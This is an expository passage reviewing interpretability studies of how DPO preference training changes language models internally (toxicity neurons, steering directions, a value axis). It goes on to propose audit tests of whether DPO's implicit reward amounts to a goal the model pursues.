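Most studies of DPO's internal effects look at one behavior at a time. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined how DPO makes GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. They focused on neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden representation, scaled by an activation that depends on the text so far. Some of these vectors make insults and obscenities more likely.

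DPO training on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.21 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The weights hardly changed, and every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that the direction is unchanged. The vectors that promote toxic text were still there, but their neurons had become less active because small changes across many layers moved the hidden representation away from the region that activates them. Reactivating the vectors brought the toxic text back, which showed that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write it without removing that ability.

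Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that this explanation covers only a small part of the effect. In four pretrained models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama 3.1 8B, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to the average values those neurons have after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, with slightly more than half moving away from toxicity and the others towards it.

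They then adjusted only the neurons that had moved away from toxicity, sorted into four groups. Toxicity fell further than with DPO for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, but less for Llama (to 0.28, compared with 0.24 for DPO) and Gemma (to 0.26, compared with 0.25). The larger reductions are unsurprising, because this selection leaves out all the neurons that moved toward toxicity. The result fits many small adjustments better than a single switch. It doesn't rule out a goal, since a network can represent one quantity across thousands of neurons.

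Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) conclude more boldly in *D-STEER* that DPO teaches models to behave as if they held certain values without believing in them. They compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's final hidden representations before and after DPO. The change was nearly the same for every prompt, with most cosine similarities to the average change above 0.9. Adding a preference direction to the original model made its answers better aligned, up to a point, and subtracting the average direction from the trained model nearly restored the original behavior.

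The experiments support claims about the geometry of the change DPO makes more strongly than claims about what the model believes. If DPO changes the final layer's activations in almost the same way for every prompt, subtracting that change must roughly restore the original output, whether or not the model has acquired a value. A network could also store a strong preference as a change along one direction.

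The theoretical part also has a gap. Raina and colleagues show that DPO pushes the hidden representation along the difference between the output weights of the preferred and rejected tokens, but that difference varies with the tokens. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the formula doesn't imply a common direction across examples with different token pairs, and that for longer answers it is exact only where the two answers first diverge.

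A fixed shift at every position would also make the implicit reward crude. Each token's raw score would change by the same amount in every context, so the rewards for two orderings of the same words would differ only through the step that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The models trained to recognize Hamiltonian cycles ranked over 99% of such pairs correctly, so DPO can learn more than a single global shift. Sources disagree about which layers hold the changes. Raina and colleagues place them in the upper layers, while *Alignment may be localized*, a post on preference tuning, finds them mostly around the middle layers. Transplanting those middle layers into the base model made preferred answers more likely.

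The best causal evidence so far comes from a study of conflicts between a model's prompt and its memory. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) gave models passages that contradicted facts they had memorized and recorded which version the models repeated. On data like the training data, DPO raised the rate at which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the passage from 59% to 96% of clear-cut cases.

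Before any of this training, Gupta and Gupta had averaged the starting model's hidden representations in cases where it followed the passage, and subtracted the average for cases where it followed its memory. This gave them a direction to test:

| Model | Intervention | Follows the passage | With a random direction instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Add the direction | 57% | 46% |
| After DPO | Subtract the direction | 43% | 70% |

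The random directions had the same length as the real one, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the difference. Adding the real direction to the starting model reproduced 35% of DPO's gain at a strength that passed all the checks for side effects. The trained model also relied on largely the same attention heads as the starting model. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. Seven of the trained model's eight most important heads for this task were among the starting model's top eight.

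Something inside the model does drive the choice here, and DPO seems to have strengthened it. But 65% of the gain remains unexplained, and subtracting the direction also made the trained model less decisive. After the subtraction, 41% of its answers did not clearly match either version, compared with 27% after subtracting a random direction. The direction also existed before DPO, which matters more for the causal claim. It represents a tendency to trust the passage, whereas the implicit reward measures how much training strengthened that tendency. The network could contain the tendency without any record of how much training changed it.

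In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something closer to an internal estimate of success. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. Once the player knew the rule, they compared Qwen3-8B's hidden representations just before and just after the words that satisfied it. The value axis is the average difference between the two.

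The axis seems to track the model's estimate of whether it is on the right path. Pushing activity towards high value on math problems made the model more likely to say its answer was correct and less likely to backtrack, and pushing it towards low value did the opposite. Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 models, each to pick one particular word from a list. The preferred word had the highest value among the options in 21% of tests before training, about chance level, and in 36.2% afterwards. The effect also appeared in unrelated coding tasks. When a prompt asked these models to use the preferred word in variable names, they wrote fewer comments, as they did when the researchers raised the value directly.

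This shows that DPO can attach an internal sign of success to behavior it rewards, although its loss has no term for one. But in almost two thirds of tests, some other word still had the highest value. Raising an option's value in the prompt also didn't make the model pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects confidence in the path the model has taken, not the appeal of the word. To cause the choice, the signal would have to act before it, but it seems to register afterward.

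### Tests that would separate the claims

A goal concerns what an answer says or brings about, so if the implicit reward were a goal, rewording an answer should barely change its score. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the answers, some implicit rewards reversed their rankings. Those rewards still describe how training changed the probabilities of particular sentences, but they can't support a claim about what the policy values.

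Changing the reference model is a second test of stability. An auditor can score the same answers against the DPO starting checkpoint, an earlier checkpoint and the pretrained model, then look for features that raise the score in all three cases. The scores will differ because each measures the policy's change from a different point in its training. If admitting uncertainty raises the score against one reference but lowers it against the others, the finding reflects the choice of reference rather than a goal of the policy.

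A version that needs more compute is to run DPO on the same pairs from different starting models. Suppose one model admits uncertainty in 10% of doubtful cases and another in 40%. If the learned reward gap multiplies the odds of admitting uncertainty by 7.4, they would end at 45% and 83%. If both instead end near 80%, training has taught something more like a target level of caution, and a fixed reward gap is the wrong description.

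To test the predictive claim, an auditor has to make the forecast before looking at the policy's behavior on the new prompts. The auditor can fit a short rule to the scores on history and geography questions, using a few features such as length, caution and agreement with the user. The auditor then freezes the rule, predicts how each feature will change on medical and legal questions, and measures those features in both models' answers.

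To address the triviality objection, the auditor should train a control policy on shuffled labels, which also has an implicit reward, fit a rule to its scores in the same way, and compare the two rules' forecasts. A second baseline assumes that each feature changes by the same amount on new prompts as on old ones. If the rule fitted to the original policy's scores forecasts no better than either baseline, those scores have no predictive value beyond describing the data that produced them.

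For agents, the forecast should be about outcomes, in line with the remedy MacDermott and colleagues suggest. In the web-search example, an auditor could make searches fail more often, or supply the information in advance. An agent that values information should stop searching when it already has the answer, while one that has merely learned to search will carry on. Changes that leave the task the same, like the rotated mazes, are also useful tests because they shouldn't affect an agent that is pursuing the goal we attribute to it.

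Testing the causal claim requires intervening on the policy's internal activity. An auditor would first look for a direction that tracks the implicit reward across many kinds of answer, with answer length held constant, and then add or subtract it while the policy writes. The auditor must also compare the effect with that of random directions of equal magnitude and check that the policy keeps its general abilities. The choice of which answers to count also matters. Gupta and Gupta found that leaving out indecisive answers changed one estimated effect by a factor of four, because the intervention itself affected how many answers were indecisive. They avoided this by fixing the set of test questions before intervening.

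Training on real preference data makes a policy cautious, polite and well organized, and teaches it to refuse some requests. The most informative test would be whether a single direction controls all of these behaviors. If one does, and it acts before the policy commits to an answer, the network has something that resembles an internal reward. If each behavior instead has its own direction, and suppressing one doesn't affect the others, the policy has a set of separate tendencies, and the implicit reward is a total that an auditor can calculate but no part of the network uses.
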